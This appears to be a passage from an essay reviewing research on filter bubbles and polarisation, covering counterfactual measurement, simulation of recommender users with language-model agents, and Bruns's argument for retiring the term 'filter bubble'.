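Stray and colleagues insist that a loop matters only if it changes what people think, and ask what the problem would be otherwise. One answer is the case of Pariser's friend, whose search for "BP" returned no news of the oil spill. Her views on BP may not have changed, and that could be the harm. Their proposal can cover her case if researchers compare her opinion with what it would have been had she seen the news, rather than with what it was before the search. Harms such as boredom, or a public that no longer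 has any stories in common, are harder to fit in.

Existing records are also a poor guide to how a feedback loop starts. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that recommenders have already influenced the data researchers analyse, so there is no record of the same users without them. The paper proposes simulating users with language models instead, which lets researchers start before a recommender has had any influence. But the results then depend on how well a language model imitates the way real people change their minds, which is the part of the loop researchers know least about.

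### Retiring the term

Bruns wants scholars and the public to give up both "filter bubble" and "echo chamber". In his later chapter he quotes the journalist Sebastian Meineck, who called the filter bubble "the dumbest metaphor of the Internet". He mainly objects that the term leads people to blame technology for problems with other causes, such as populist politicians, poor civic education and growing inequality. Strong partisans, he argues, do encounter opposing views but dismiss them at once, so they do the filtering themselves. He thinks measures against imaginary bubbles will fail and use up effort that should go into fighting abuse and misinformation, for which he still holds platforms responsible.

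He wants researchers to study polarisation instead, and to ask when it turns from a normal part of democracy into something destructive. He cites five symptoms of destructive polarisation that he and colleagues, led by Esau, proposed in 2023. Opposing groups stop communicating, people dismiss information that doesn't suit them, debates lose their complexity, emotional language shuts out opponents, and the most extreme voices get the most attention. Researchers could rate the severity of each symptom.

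Like findings on filter bubbles, findings on polarisation depend on the definition. The Reuters Institute review distinguishes disagreement about issues from dislike of the other side, and reports that in the long run the first has declined in many countries while the second has grown in some. Bruns himself warns that the word "polarisation" suggests two equal poles, which suits the United States better than countries with many parties, where the deepest divide may run between the centre and the populist fringes.

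His case for retiring the term is strongest for claims about whole societies, which he mostly discusses. It is weaker for a recommender that gradually offers someone fewer subjects, because studying polarisation would not show whether that was happening. Researchers also cannot ban the term. Journalists use it, and British members of parliament increasingly do too, according to the Reuters Institute review.

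Researchers could still partly follow Bruns by reporting what they measured and leaving the term out of the result. "YouTube's recommendations were milder than the videos these viewers chose" is a complete finding. Adding whether the viewers were in a filter bubble would show which definition the researchers preferred but give readers no more information about YouTube.
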